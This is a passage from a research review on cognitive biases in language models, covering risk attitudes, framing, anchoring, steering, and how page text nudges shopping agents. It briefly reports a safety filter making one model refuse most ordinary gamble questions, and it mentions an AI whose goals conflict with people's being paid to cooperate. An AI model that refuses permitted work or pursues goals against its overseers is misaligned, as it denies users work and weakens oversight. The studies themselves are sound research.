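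The rephrasings included "5 in 10 times" for "50%", and the added sentences included a claim that most people choose the certain amount. None of these changes described a gain as a loss, so the near-zero results for three of the models are good evidence of stability on this one gamble but don't test gain–loss framing. Mikaelson and colleagues expect language models to show framing effects and say that the subject needs a fuller analysis. All of their gambles had even odds, so the results may not extend to small chances of very large gains or losses.

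Some of the variation in Opus 5's choices was sensible. Its certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a person, whose preferences it had to guess. In the pension scenario, it noted that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. The order of the options gives no such reason to change an answer, but changing the order moved the certainty equivalent by almost a token.

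The researchers couldn't estimate Opus 5.5's risk attitudes because it refused so many questions. It refused every time when choosing tokens for itself, and 69% of the time when choosing for a person. In a scenario about how much independence an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 prompts.

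Mikaelson and colleagues call the refusals a more extreme form of risk aversion. But refusing isn't the same as choosing the safe option, and the refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason. They were still highly sensitive to order, a presentation effect that a study recording only completed choices would miss.

### An earlier trend in the opposite direction

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that newer and larger models had preferences more like people's. The researchers tested 12 GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, released between 2022 and 2024, on 16 classic questions. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concerned beliefs, such as judgements of probability. Each model answered each question 100 times.

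One preference question, like Tversky and Kahneman's problem about being $300 or $500 richer, tests whether choices depend on a reference point. In one version, a person who has received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, a person who has received $2,000 chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Like most people, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and they did so in every run. Llama 3 70B chose the sure option in every run of both versions.

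Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and its successor, Claude 3 Opus, did so for four. On the ten belief questions, newer models gave more correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. The largest models differed on the loss-aversion question. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave human-like answers in 88% of runs and Claude 3 Opus in 66%, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave none.

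### Why the trends disagree

The age of the models could explain the disagreement. The newest models Bini and colleagues tested date from 2024, close to where Mikaelson and colleagues' series begins. Models may have become more human-like up to GPT-4's generation and less so afterwards.

The questions also differ in whether calculation favors one answer. In the reference-point question, both options have the same average payoff, so calculating it gives no reason to prefer either. One option always has a better average in Ge and colleagues' gambles, and nearly always in Mikaelson and colleagues' choices. Most of Bini and colleagues' belief questions similarly have an answer that a model can work out. All three sets of results make sense if the main improvement is in calculating an answer and then using it. The reference-point question is also a famous problem from 1979, used with its original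 numbers, so the larger models may have learned the human answers from their training data.

The third difference is reasoning. None of the 12 models was a reasoning model, and the required answer format made them choose before explaining their choice. But OpenAI's models approached neutrality without their built-in reasoning, so a reasoning mode can't be the whole explanation.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) directly tests reasoning on questions with no calculable answer. The experiment used 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant cue. The models answered on a numbered scale, and the bias score was the shift in their answers between versions, as a fraction of the scale.

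In each of four model families, reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. GPT-5.1 gives the cleanest comparison, because Kraishan could switch its reasoning on and off. Its average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without, a difference within the margin of error. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the shifts either. Anchoring still had an effect in the same direction as in people, but the framing scenarios moved all seven models in the opposite direction.

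GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were tested in both Kraishan's experiment and Ge and colleagues' gambles. They were close to ideal payoff maximisers in the gambles but no better than their non-reasoning counterparts in Kraishan's scenarios, so the type of task is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. The evidence is limited because Kraishan used only five scenarios for each bias, and GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 reasoning tokens whatever limit the prompt set. Kraishan also cites an earlier comparison by Knipper and colleagues in which framing affected DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ less than other models, though they had no similar advantage on other biases.

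A more decisive experiment would give GPT-5.6 or a similar model new versions of the reference-point question, with reasoning on and off. In some versions the two options would have equal averages, and in others one average would be slightly better. A model that only calculates should switch to the better option as soon as the averages differ. A model with a reference point would need a larger difference before switching, and how large would depend on whether the options were gains or losses.

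### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to remove the biases with instructions. They told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. These gains are small, since human-like answers often made up more than half of the answers to preference questions. Telling models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the rational share on preference questions by 3.9 points.

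More detailed prompts didn't help on the three questions based on prospect theory. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no benefit, and adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by about 29 points. The summary may have steered the models toward the typical human answers. Researchers at the CFA Institute also found that explaining framing bias to a model had little effect.

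### Stable attitudes to risk

A model can have a stable attitude to risk and still respond to framing. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models and 100 people on steering a drone through wind, prioritising patients and investing money. Participants rated the danger of each situation from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared how cautiously they acted at the same perceived danger. This comparison distinguishes a model that underestimates a risk from one that recognises the risk and accepts it.

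Five of the six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept the same order from most to least cautious across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone ranking and either of the others falls to 0.33, which could easily be chance with only six models. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the 100 people did, though so few models could hardly vary as much.

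Sun and colleagues' results suggest that testing how cautious two models are in one setting can help predict which will be more cautious in another. The results don't show whether either model would stay as cautious if the wording changed, because the study didn't describe the same outcomes as both gains and losses.

### The newest models

There appears to be no published gain–loss framing test of any general-purpose model released since September 2026, such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Chandramouli and Gernand published their study in November 2026 but tested six older models.

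The closest recent evidence comes from Jev, a specialised decision model that Imperatrice and colleagues tested in September and October 2026. Besides the framing problems, they gave it a shoplifting case preceded by an irrelevant statement of the sum of two dice. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9. In an earlier experiment with the same two numbers, people's averages were 5.28 and 7.81 months. The difference for Jev was about an eighth as large, but Jev isn't a general-purpose model, so this is weak evidence about the newest chatbots and the agents built on them.

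## Evidence on causes from training and from inside the models

Several different causes could produce the same shift in a model's answers. The table lists four candidates, with a prediction from each.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Models copy human choices described in text | Models make the typical human choice most often on famous problems, and choose differently after reading about people who choose differently |
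| Wording carries information about what the speaker knows or wants | The effect shrinks when the prompt supplies the missing information or says that chance decided the wording |
| Later training on human preferences changes attitudes to risk | The effect is absent or weaker before this training |
| An internal computation mixes an irrelevant number into the answer | A number with no bearing on the question still moves the answer, through connections that researchers can find |

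More than one explanation can be true. For example, a model could learn anchoring from human text and then do it through a particular set of connections.

The advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues offers some support for the idea that models treat wording as information. When the prompt mentioned the chance of failure, all seven models rated the risk higher, by 0.285 points on average. They also reported more confidence in their advice. A model would rate the risk higher if it treated the mention of failure as a hint of doubt, but also if it only associated failure with danger. Chandramouli and Gernand found that framing gaps shrank in most models once information cards were available. This is expected if models treat wording as information, but the cards also favoured the safe option. A better test would be to tell a model that a coin toss had decided the wording, which would remove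 the hint and leave the words unchanged.

### Copying people described in the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B copy reported human choices, running each model 100 times per condition. The prompt described six coin flips, each with a possible gain of $6. The possible loss rose from $2 in the first flip to $7 in the last. The prompt then gave invented answers from a sample of either 10,583 or 43 people. In one version, half of them accepted a possible loss of $3 and most refused anything larger. In the other, most accepted losses up to $6. The models then made their own choices.

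The researchers estimated λ by dividing $6 by the smallest loss a model refused, dividing $6 by the largest loss it accepted, and averaging the two results. The last row shows the λ that this formula gives for a chooser who copies the described people exactly, accepting losses up to $3 in the first version and up to $6 in the second.

| Chooser | λ, loss-averse people (large / small sample) | λ, gain-seeking people (large / small sample) |
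|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 / 1.22 | 1.07 / 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.74 / 1.74 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Exact copy | 1.75 | 0.93 |

Qwen copied the described people almost perfectly, while GPT-4o copied them less. Someone who accepts every flip with a positive average payoff and refuses the even one scores 1.10 on this measure. Also refusing the flip with a $5 loss raises the score to 1.35. GPT-4o's averages therefore suggest that the description mainly changed its answer to the $5 flip, where refusing costs only 50 cents on average. When GPT-4o answered all the flips together, the description affected only its answer to the even flip, where accepting and refusing have the same average payoff.

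Sample size made no significant difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as shallow copying, since a small group may not represent people in general. Their criticism is fair where 60% of 43 people agreed, which could easily happen by chance, but less so where 75% did.

Another of their experiments used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt said that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who wanted more money would. Both models then favoured sure payments in Tenits, about as strongly as when the prompt said that people had given up money to get them. GPT-4o inferred in every run that people preferred Tenits. However, the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", which gives a reader reason to look for a preference.

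Finally, the researchers gave the models the abstract of a scientific paper before the coin flips. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which reports a λ of 1.96, and 1.04 after that of a re-analysis that found a λ of 1.07. Qwen's estimates were 1.17 and 1.05, respectively. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that followed the paper was also following instructions.

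Without a paper or that instruction, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09, almost exactly the score of a chooser who takes every favourable flip and refuses the even one. GPT-4o's training text very probably included many reports that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, yet the model did not choose that way by default. The experiments show that models readily copy people described in a prompt, but give little support to the idea that training on text about loss aversion makes a model loss averse.

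### Before and after later training

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a two-step experiment on whether 32 cognitive biases come from learning to predict text (pretraining) or from later training to follow instructions. The researchers first repeated the instruction training on the same data with different random seeds to see how much the biases varied by chance. They then checked which models had similar patterns of bias, to compare the influence of pretraining with that of the instruction data. They concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that later training modifies them.

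Anchoring also appears before instruction tuning. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Before each of 100 factual questions, they put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that contained a low or high number. The table shows how far the average answer moved, as a percentage of the range of possible answers.

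| Model | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before tuning | −11.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after tuning | −14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before tuning | −3.5 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after tuning | −6.3 | +2.3 |

Both models anchored without later training, so it cannot be the only cause of their anchoring. Later training strengthened Qwen's anchoring on average and had mixed effects on Llama's. The experiment did not measure attitudes to risk, which later training might affect more.

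### Tracing an anchor through the model

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman then looked for the internal connections that carry the anchor. They gave the models nine answer options per question, including the correct answer and both anchors, and measured

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor's option

where the scores are the model's raw preferences before it converts them to probabilities. The anchor lowered m in all four models. To find the connections responsible, the researchers used attribution patching:

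1. Run the model on a control prompt with a row of Xs in place of the anchor, and record the signal on every connection between its components.
2. Run it on the prompt with the anchor and record the signals again.
3. For each connection, multiply the difference between the two signals by the amount that a small change in that signal would alter m. This estimates how much of the anchor's effect the connection carries, without a separate run for each one.
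4. Rank the connections and test the highest-ranked. Run the control prompt again, but replace the signals on all other connections with those from the anchored run, and see how much of the drop in m disappears.

If m falls from 3 to 1 with the anchor, for example, and protecting the chosen connections brings it back to 2.6, they account for 80% of the effect. The top 5% of connections accounted for these percentages:

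| Model | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before tuning | 92 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after tuning | 89 | 107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before tuning | 68 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after tuning | 41 | 86 |

A figure above 100 means that m rose past its original value. Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing, so the method found connections that matter.

About two-thirds of the top connections were the same for low and high anchors, which suggests that a model handles both in much the same way. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. In the untuned Qwen model, its own top connections recovered 92% of the low-anchor effect, while the tuned model's top connections recovered only 29%. A fix that blocks particular connections might therefore stop working after further training.

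These results support the idea that the model's internal computation mixes in an irrelevant number, since the slot machine's number has no bearing on the question. But that number also exactly matches one of the nine options, so part of the effect could be a tendency to choose something the prompt has already mentioned. That tendency would not explain why a free estimate moves only partway towards an anchor. The measure m also tracks anchoring poorly in some cases. For high anchors in the tuned Llama model, its correlation with the shift in the average answer was only 0.18.

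Llama's important connections were mostly in its early layers, which fits the finding by Huang, Bie and colleagues that anchors acted early in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's were in the middle and late layers, so anchoring does not depend mainly on early layers in every model.

*Framing Matters* (2026) reports that when framing changes a model's choice, the change emerges in late layers, close to the final decision. The researchers used the logit lens, which translates the activity at each layer into words as if the model had to answer at that point. Framing could still begin to influence the choice earlier, in activity that this method cannot translate into an answer.

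### Moving a model's appetite for risk

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see whether its choices change. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, did this with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They first had it choose 3,000 times between two gambles, each of which paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a new random one replaced the other. Gambles with combinations of probabilities that the model preferred tended to stay longer, so the researchers could identify those preferences from the record of choices.

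Next, they asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded its internal activity. They used regression to find the pattern of activity that best predicted the preferences. This pattern is called a direction, because adding more or less of it moves the model's internal state along a line. When the model faced new choices, such as a sure $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000, adding the direction made the model gamble more, and subtracting it made the model gamble less. The direction also changed the model's ratings of everyday risks such as bungee jumping.

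A direction built from the difference between words such as "danger" and "safety", scaled to the same size, had little effect on choices between gambles. The change in choices therefore did not come only from disturbing the model. However, the original gambles differed in average payoff as well as in risk, so the direction that did change choices may partly represent how good a gamble looks. Each test choice also involved only gains or only losses, so the test cannot show whether steering changed λ.

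The direction also depended on how the researchers measured preferences. They built a second direction from the highest price the model would pay for each gamble, and it also worked on the test choices. The two directions had a correlation of 0.64 in a late layer but −0.63 in the first layer. If both methods measured one stable attitude to risk, there would be no obvious reason for the negative correlation.

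### Why steering can reduce a bias without finding its cause

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used steering to reduce biases in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it, and took the average difference in internal activity between the two as the bias direction. Subtracting this direction while the models answered lowered the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. The tests covered judgement biases such as anchoring and framing, as well as order effects, stereotypes and habits in answering surveys.

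Random directions reduced bias about as much as the learned ones. At one steering strength, the learned direction for judgement biases lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, and random directions lowered it by 0.111. For Qwen, the figures were 0.120 and 0.123. The difference was not significant in any of the eight comparisons across models and types of bias. Huang and colleagues argue that the learned directions still capture something meaningful because they did slightly better overall, but the difference is too small to support that conclusion.

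A simpler explanation is that strong steering damages the model, and a damaged model may stop giving the answers that count as biased. In an early check, accuracy on easy questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100% to 6.7% at a steering strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0. Llama kept its abilities on a larger set of 25 benchmarks, but that test used a strength of only 0.1, which lowered its bias score by 5% to 9%. The reductions of 26% to 30% in Llama required strengths between 1.6 and 3.0. Steering Qwen against judgement biases lowered its average score on the benchmarks by 19 percentage points.

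Averaged over these two models and GPT-4o-mini, a plain instruction to think carefully and use only objective facts raised accuracy on framing questions from 17.7% to 24.3%. But it lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 62.8% on questions about the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell assets that have gained value more readily than those that have lost it.

Even if steering with a direction changes a model's choices clearly more than steering with random ones, that direction may play no part in the model's ordinary choices. To show that the model normally uses it, researchers would have to remove it during ordinary runs and find that the bias disappears while other abilities remain. Attribution patching comes closer because it uses the signals that an anchor itself produces. The same caution applies to injecting internal states into agents in a simulated market.

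Finding information inside a model is even weaker evidence. *Representation Without Control* (2026) examines the realization effect, in which people's willingness to take risks depends on whether an earlier gain or loss is final or only on paper. The models' choices responded to this distinction but did not reliably follow the human pattern. The researchers argue that being able to read the distinction from a model's activity does not show that the distinction determines the choice. The same problem affects a result in *CogBias*, where a simple classifier used internal activity to tell with 97.8% accuracy whether a prompt encouraged or discouraged a shortcut. The two prompts gave opposite advice, so the classifier may have detected the advice rather than the bias.

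### Training a risk-averse character

Ge and colleagues compared conversational models with mathematically trained ones, and their results suggested that later training can change attitudes to risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* by training models to be cautious. Their motive was safety, since a risk-averse AI system whose goals conflict with people's might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating rather than take risks to gain more.

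They aimed for a specific degree of caution, described by the function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is a change in the agent's money in dollars. Under this function, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. The function has no reference point, because adding the same amount to every outcome never changes the choice. It can still resemble loss aversion. With an even chance of losing $50, the agent needs a possible gain of about $105, roughly what λ = 2 would imply for someone who values money linearly. With a possible loss of $5, it needs only about $5.26. Testing several sizes of gamble is therefore necessary to separate this kind of caution from loss aversion.

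The researchers wrote 12 versions of a character description, each with 8 to 13 first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". One copy of a model, the teacher, had the description in its prompt. Another copy, the student, answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain situations without seeing the description. Training then made the student's answers more like what the teacher would have written. None of the questions offered a choice between two gambles with numerical probabilities, so the test format was new to the student.

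The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the target function, before and after training with the description that worked best on each model's money gambles.

| Test | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own money | 44 → 54 | 10 → 86 | 19 → 39 | 14 → 91 |
| Agent's computing time | 37 → 54 | 19 → 75 | 29 → 43 | 23 → 81 |
| A user's money | 45 → 55 | 23 → 57 | 32 → 40 | 21 → 26 |
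| Lives saved | 39 → 33 | 16 → 32 | 28 → 28 | 15 → 15 |
| Gambles that test for too much caution | 60 → 55 | 79 → 76 | 68 → 63 | 82 → 62 |

Training had a large effect on the Gemma models and a small one on the Qwen models. The effect also depended on the character described. On Gemma 4 31B, a risk-seeking character lowered the figure for the agent's own money from 14% to 3%, while a character who cared for a small-town mineral collection raised it only to 19%. Statements about identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better on all four models than instructions for specific situations.

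The new attitude carried over best to computing time, but the description had named computing power as a resource to be careful with. It also told the agent to follow users' wishes about their own resources, so the weak results for users' money may partly reflect the description rather than a failure to generalise. In support of this, Gemma 4 31B reached 81% on users' money after training on worked answers to small gambles, which included no such instruction. That training raised its score on lives saved only to 35%.

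A model can score well at large stakes without having learned the whole function. In one test, the agent chose between a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and a 22% chance of the same loss with a much larger possible gain. The penalty for losing that much is so great that the function ranks the option with the smaller chance of loss higher. On gambles close to the point of indifference, where the exact curve matters, the trained Gemma 4 31B answered without calculating and was too cautious every time.

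Excessive caution also appeared in the ordinary tests. All 12 descriptions made Gemma 4 31B worse at accepting favourable gambles, lowering its scores from 82% to between 62% and 78%. General knowledge scores barely changed, but the average preference for immediate rewards rose in all four models. In Qwen3.5 9B, it rose from 55% to between 63% and 78%, depending on the description. The mineral-collection character also raised it to 63%, so some of this side effect may come from the training process rather than from learning to avoid risk.

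## Experiments with shopping agents

In most of the experiments so far, the wording under test was part of the question. A shopping agent instead reads it on a web page while carrying out a task, such as buying the best headphones in a shop. To find out what affects the agent's choice, researchers change the price, the rating, the order of the products or a line of text on the page, but keep the product the same. They can also rerun the same simulated shop when new models appear, as *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) did with models from August and December 2025.

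### Two products and one added line

The broadest of these experiments is in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The researchers ran 17 models through more than 80,000 trials in a mock shop, using their software, ABxLab, to edit each web page before the agent read it. Each agent started with two product pages open and an instruction to add the best product to the cart. It could click, scroll and switch between pages, up to ten actions in total, and it kept written notes.

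In two-thirds of the trials, one of the products carried an extra line. There were ten such lines, two of each type:

| Type | What the lines said |
|---|---|
| Authority | Leading experts recommend it; it is the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site |
| Popularity | It is a best seller; more than 50,000 customers have bought it |
| Scarcity | It is a limited edition; it is available only for the next hour |
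| Incentive | Shipping is free; buy one and get one free |
| Drawback | A newer version exists; buyers cannot return it |

The 50 ordinary pairs of products differed by up to 10 points out of 100 in rating and by up to 50% in price. Cherep and colleagues also tested pairs with equal ratings, and pairs with equal ratings and equal prices. The table shows effects in percentage points. Each effect is roughly the share of choices that went to the product with the feature minus the share that went to its rival, other things being equal. An effect of 60 means a split of about 80 to 20, and an effect of 10 means 55 to 45. A drawback of one product counts as a line in favour of the other.

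| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line | Added line, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 | −5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.2 | 61.0 | 24.2 | 18.7 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −13.6 | 43.1 | 21.2 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
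| GPT-4.1 | 7.7 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −2.0 | 65.6 | 6.4 | 23.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −21.1 | 20.6 | 34.3 | −4.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 73.8 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.3 | 36.6 | 28.2 | 3.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
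| Llama 4 Scout | 23.1 | 50.6 | 16.5 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| o4-mini | 11.1 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

Most agents seem to have chosen by rating if the ratings differed and, if not, usually by price. When the ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick's price effect rose from 30.2 points to 93.2, which means it took the cheaper product about 97% of the time. Once one product was clearly cheaper, the size of the price difference had little effect. The added lines had their largest effects when neither rating nor price could decide the choice. Order also mattered more in those cases, and 12 of the 17 models favoured the product they had opened second.

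In a smaller test with three products instead of two, the highest rating had an effect of 74 to 98 points across six models, while an added line of text had an effect of only 5 to 25 points. Such a line may therefore matter less in a real shop, where products rarely tie on both rating and price.

### Were the agents more suggestible than people?

Thirty people made 50 choices each among the ordinary pairs. Only the added lines had an effect on them clearly different from zero, and the Wirecutter line seems to have produced most of it. Averaged over all the features, the effect was about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 points for the models. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more susceptible than people.

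That conclusion holds for ratings and, in most models, for prices, but it is much weaker for the added lines. On the ordinary pairs, the only ones that people saw, nine of the 17 models responded less to the lines than people did, and the median model's effect was 8.8 points. The other eight had effects of 13 to 37 points, so some agents are much more suggestible than people. The largest effects, of 50 points or more, come from a condition that was not tested on people.

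The agents' attention to ratings and prices isn't obviously a fault either. They had to pick the best product for a user with no stated tastes, and choosing a better rating or a lower price is sensible. The 30 people presumably had their own tastes, which would partly cancel out in the average. A model at a low temperature gives nearly the same answer every time, so even a slight preference can produce an effect of 90 points.

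The agents' choices depended heavily on how the prompt described the user. The added lines had almost no effect when the prompt said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. When it said that the user valued them highly, the agents followed the lines nearly every time and mostly disregarded price and rating. Newer models can depend on the description just as much. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), three models chose products from pictures of shop shelves. They read the prices almost perfectly but didn't choose by them until the prompt described a shopper on a budget. Two of the three, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, then responded to price about as strongly as sales of real brands do on average.

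### Which of the lines test framing?

Cherep and colleagues call the two drawbacks "negative framing", and both changed the agents' choices. However, each drawback also adds a fact about the purchase. A product that buyers can't return is a worse purchase, and an agent that avoids it is responding to the terms of sale. A framing test would describe the same terms in two ways, for example as a right to return the product within 30 days or as the loss of that right after 30 days.

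ABxLab provides good evidence that text on a page sways many agents, but hardly any evidence about reference points. Its authority, popularity and scarcity lines don't change the terms of sale, but they aren't framing tests because they don't contrast gains with losses. Its incentives aren't even nudges, because they change what the buyer gets. One of them, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", had the second-largest effect of the ten lines, after Wirecutter's recommendation. With equal ratings and prices, its effect was 58 points for consumables such as cheese and cookies, where a second item is useful, and still 49 points for durable goods such as mirrors and video projectors, where most people need only one.

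### A game with hidden prizes

It is hard to say whether an agent was wrong to buy a best seller, because nobody knows which product was better. Cherep, Maes and Singh avoided this problem in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (PNAS, June 2026) by using a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize. The numbers are hidden, and uncovering one usually takes 2 points off the player's score. The player then picks a basket and scores its prizes, weighted by how much each type is worth. A good player uncovers only enough numbers to find a good basket.

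The preprint *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) compared 14 models with earlier results from people. In one nudge, the player could accept a default basket at the start. People ended up with that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it every time. Accepting usually raised the score, because the default was the basket with the most prizes before weighting. People's average score rose from 161 to 175, and nearly all the models reached 175 to 179. A model that accepts whatever the game offers can therefore still score high. People weren't selective either, and according to the preprint they accepted good and bad defaults equally often.

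Another nudge suggested a basket at random. People took the suggestion 35% of the time when it came before their first choice and 25% when it came afterwards. Many models took the later suggestion in 42% to 77% of games. Five models, including GPT-4o, matched people's scores without suggestions but fell behind with them. The suggestions did have some value, because each came with one high-value prize already uncovered.

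The game could also reduce the points deducted for uncovering one row from 3 to 1. When that row was not the most valuable, people started there 57% of the time, GPT-5 mini 95% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100%. Because this nudge saves points, it is partly an incentive.

The last nudge uncovered six numbers at the start. People scored 163 on average when the numbers were random and 175 when the researchers picked the most useful ones. GPT-5 improved from 172 to 180, close to the best achievable average of about 184. GPT-4o-mini did not benefit from the more useful numbers. It stayed between 130 and 138, below the 150 a player would get by picking at random.

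GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in how they responded to defaults, suggestions or the cheaper row. For GPT-5, this depended on how long it reasoned. With minimal reasoning it took the default 99% of the time, and with medium reasoning it did so less often than people. In the default game, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost about 100 times as much. A company that limits reasoning to save money may get a more suggestible version of the same model.

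### The price of a sentence

If an agent picks the best seller every time, the percentage of choices can't show whether it would still do so at a higher price. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo addressed this by testing the effect of an added sentence against a higher price. They showed a model two headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. Then they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%. The sentence's price equivalent is the extra price at which the model chooses the product half the time. They ran 113,472 trials, and balanced which product carried the sentence and which came first. The models only had to say which product they would recommend, so the experiment tests the final decision but not the browsing before it.

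One sentence described a pair of headphones as the best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers. At equal prices, GPT-4o recommended that pair in all 144 trials. Its share fell as the price rose and crossed 50% between the steps at 12% and 18%. Buecheler and colleagues locate the crossing by drawing a straight line between the two steps. If the shares there had been 56% and 16%, for example, the result would be

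12 + 6 × (56 − 50) / (56 − 16) = 12.9%

which is the price equivalent they found. On headphones that cost $130, this is about $17. GPT-4o would be as likely to recommend the best seller at $147 as an otherwise identical pair at $130.

When prices were equal, agents also chose the product with a neutral factual sentence almost every time, but the sentence's price equivalent was only 2.0%. ABxLab had no neutral line for comparison, so when two products tie on everything else, part of an added line's effect may come from its presence rather than its content.

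The table gives price equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the price. The first column shows how often a model picked the more expensive of two otherwise identical products when their prices differed by 10%. Jev is the specialised decision model that Imperatrice and colleagues also tested.

| Model | Picks the dearer product (%) | Over 10,000 customers | Audio experts recommend it | Few left in stock | Kept, not returned |
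|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 12.9 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 or less | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku | 18 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Nova Micro | 44 | over 110 | 1.9 | 1.2 | over 110 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jev | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

These figures don't rank the models by how suggestible they are. In the simplest model of the choice, the price equivalent is

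pull of the sentence / sensitivity to price

so a model that hardly notices prices gets a large figure even if the sentence has little pull. This is the likely reason for the extreme results from Nova Micro, a small Amazon model. Within a price-sensitive model, the comparison between sentences is more useful. GPT-4o chose the product with few left in stock 95% of the time at equal prices, yet would pay only 1.6% more for it. Claude Sonnet avoided that product, choosing it only 19% of the time.

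The figures are also approximate. GPT-4o's 12.9% is an average over six pairs of headphones, whose separate estimates ranged from 10.0% to more than 26%. Rephrasing the question changed the strongest results by up to 8 points.

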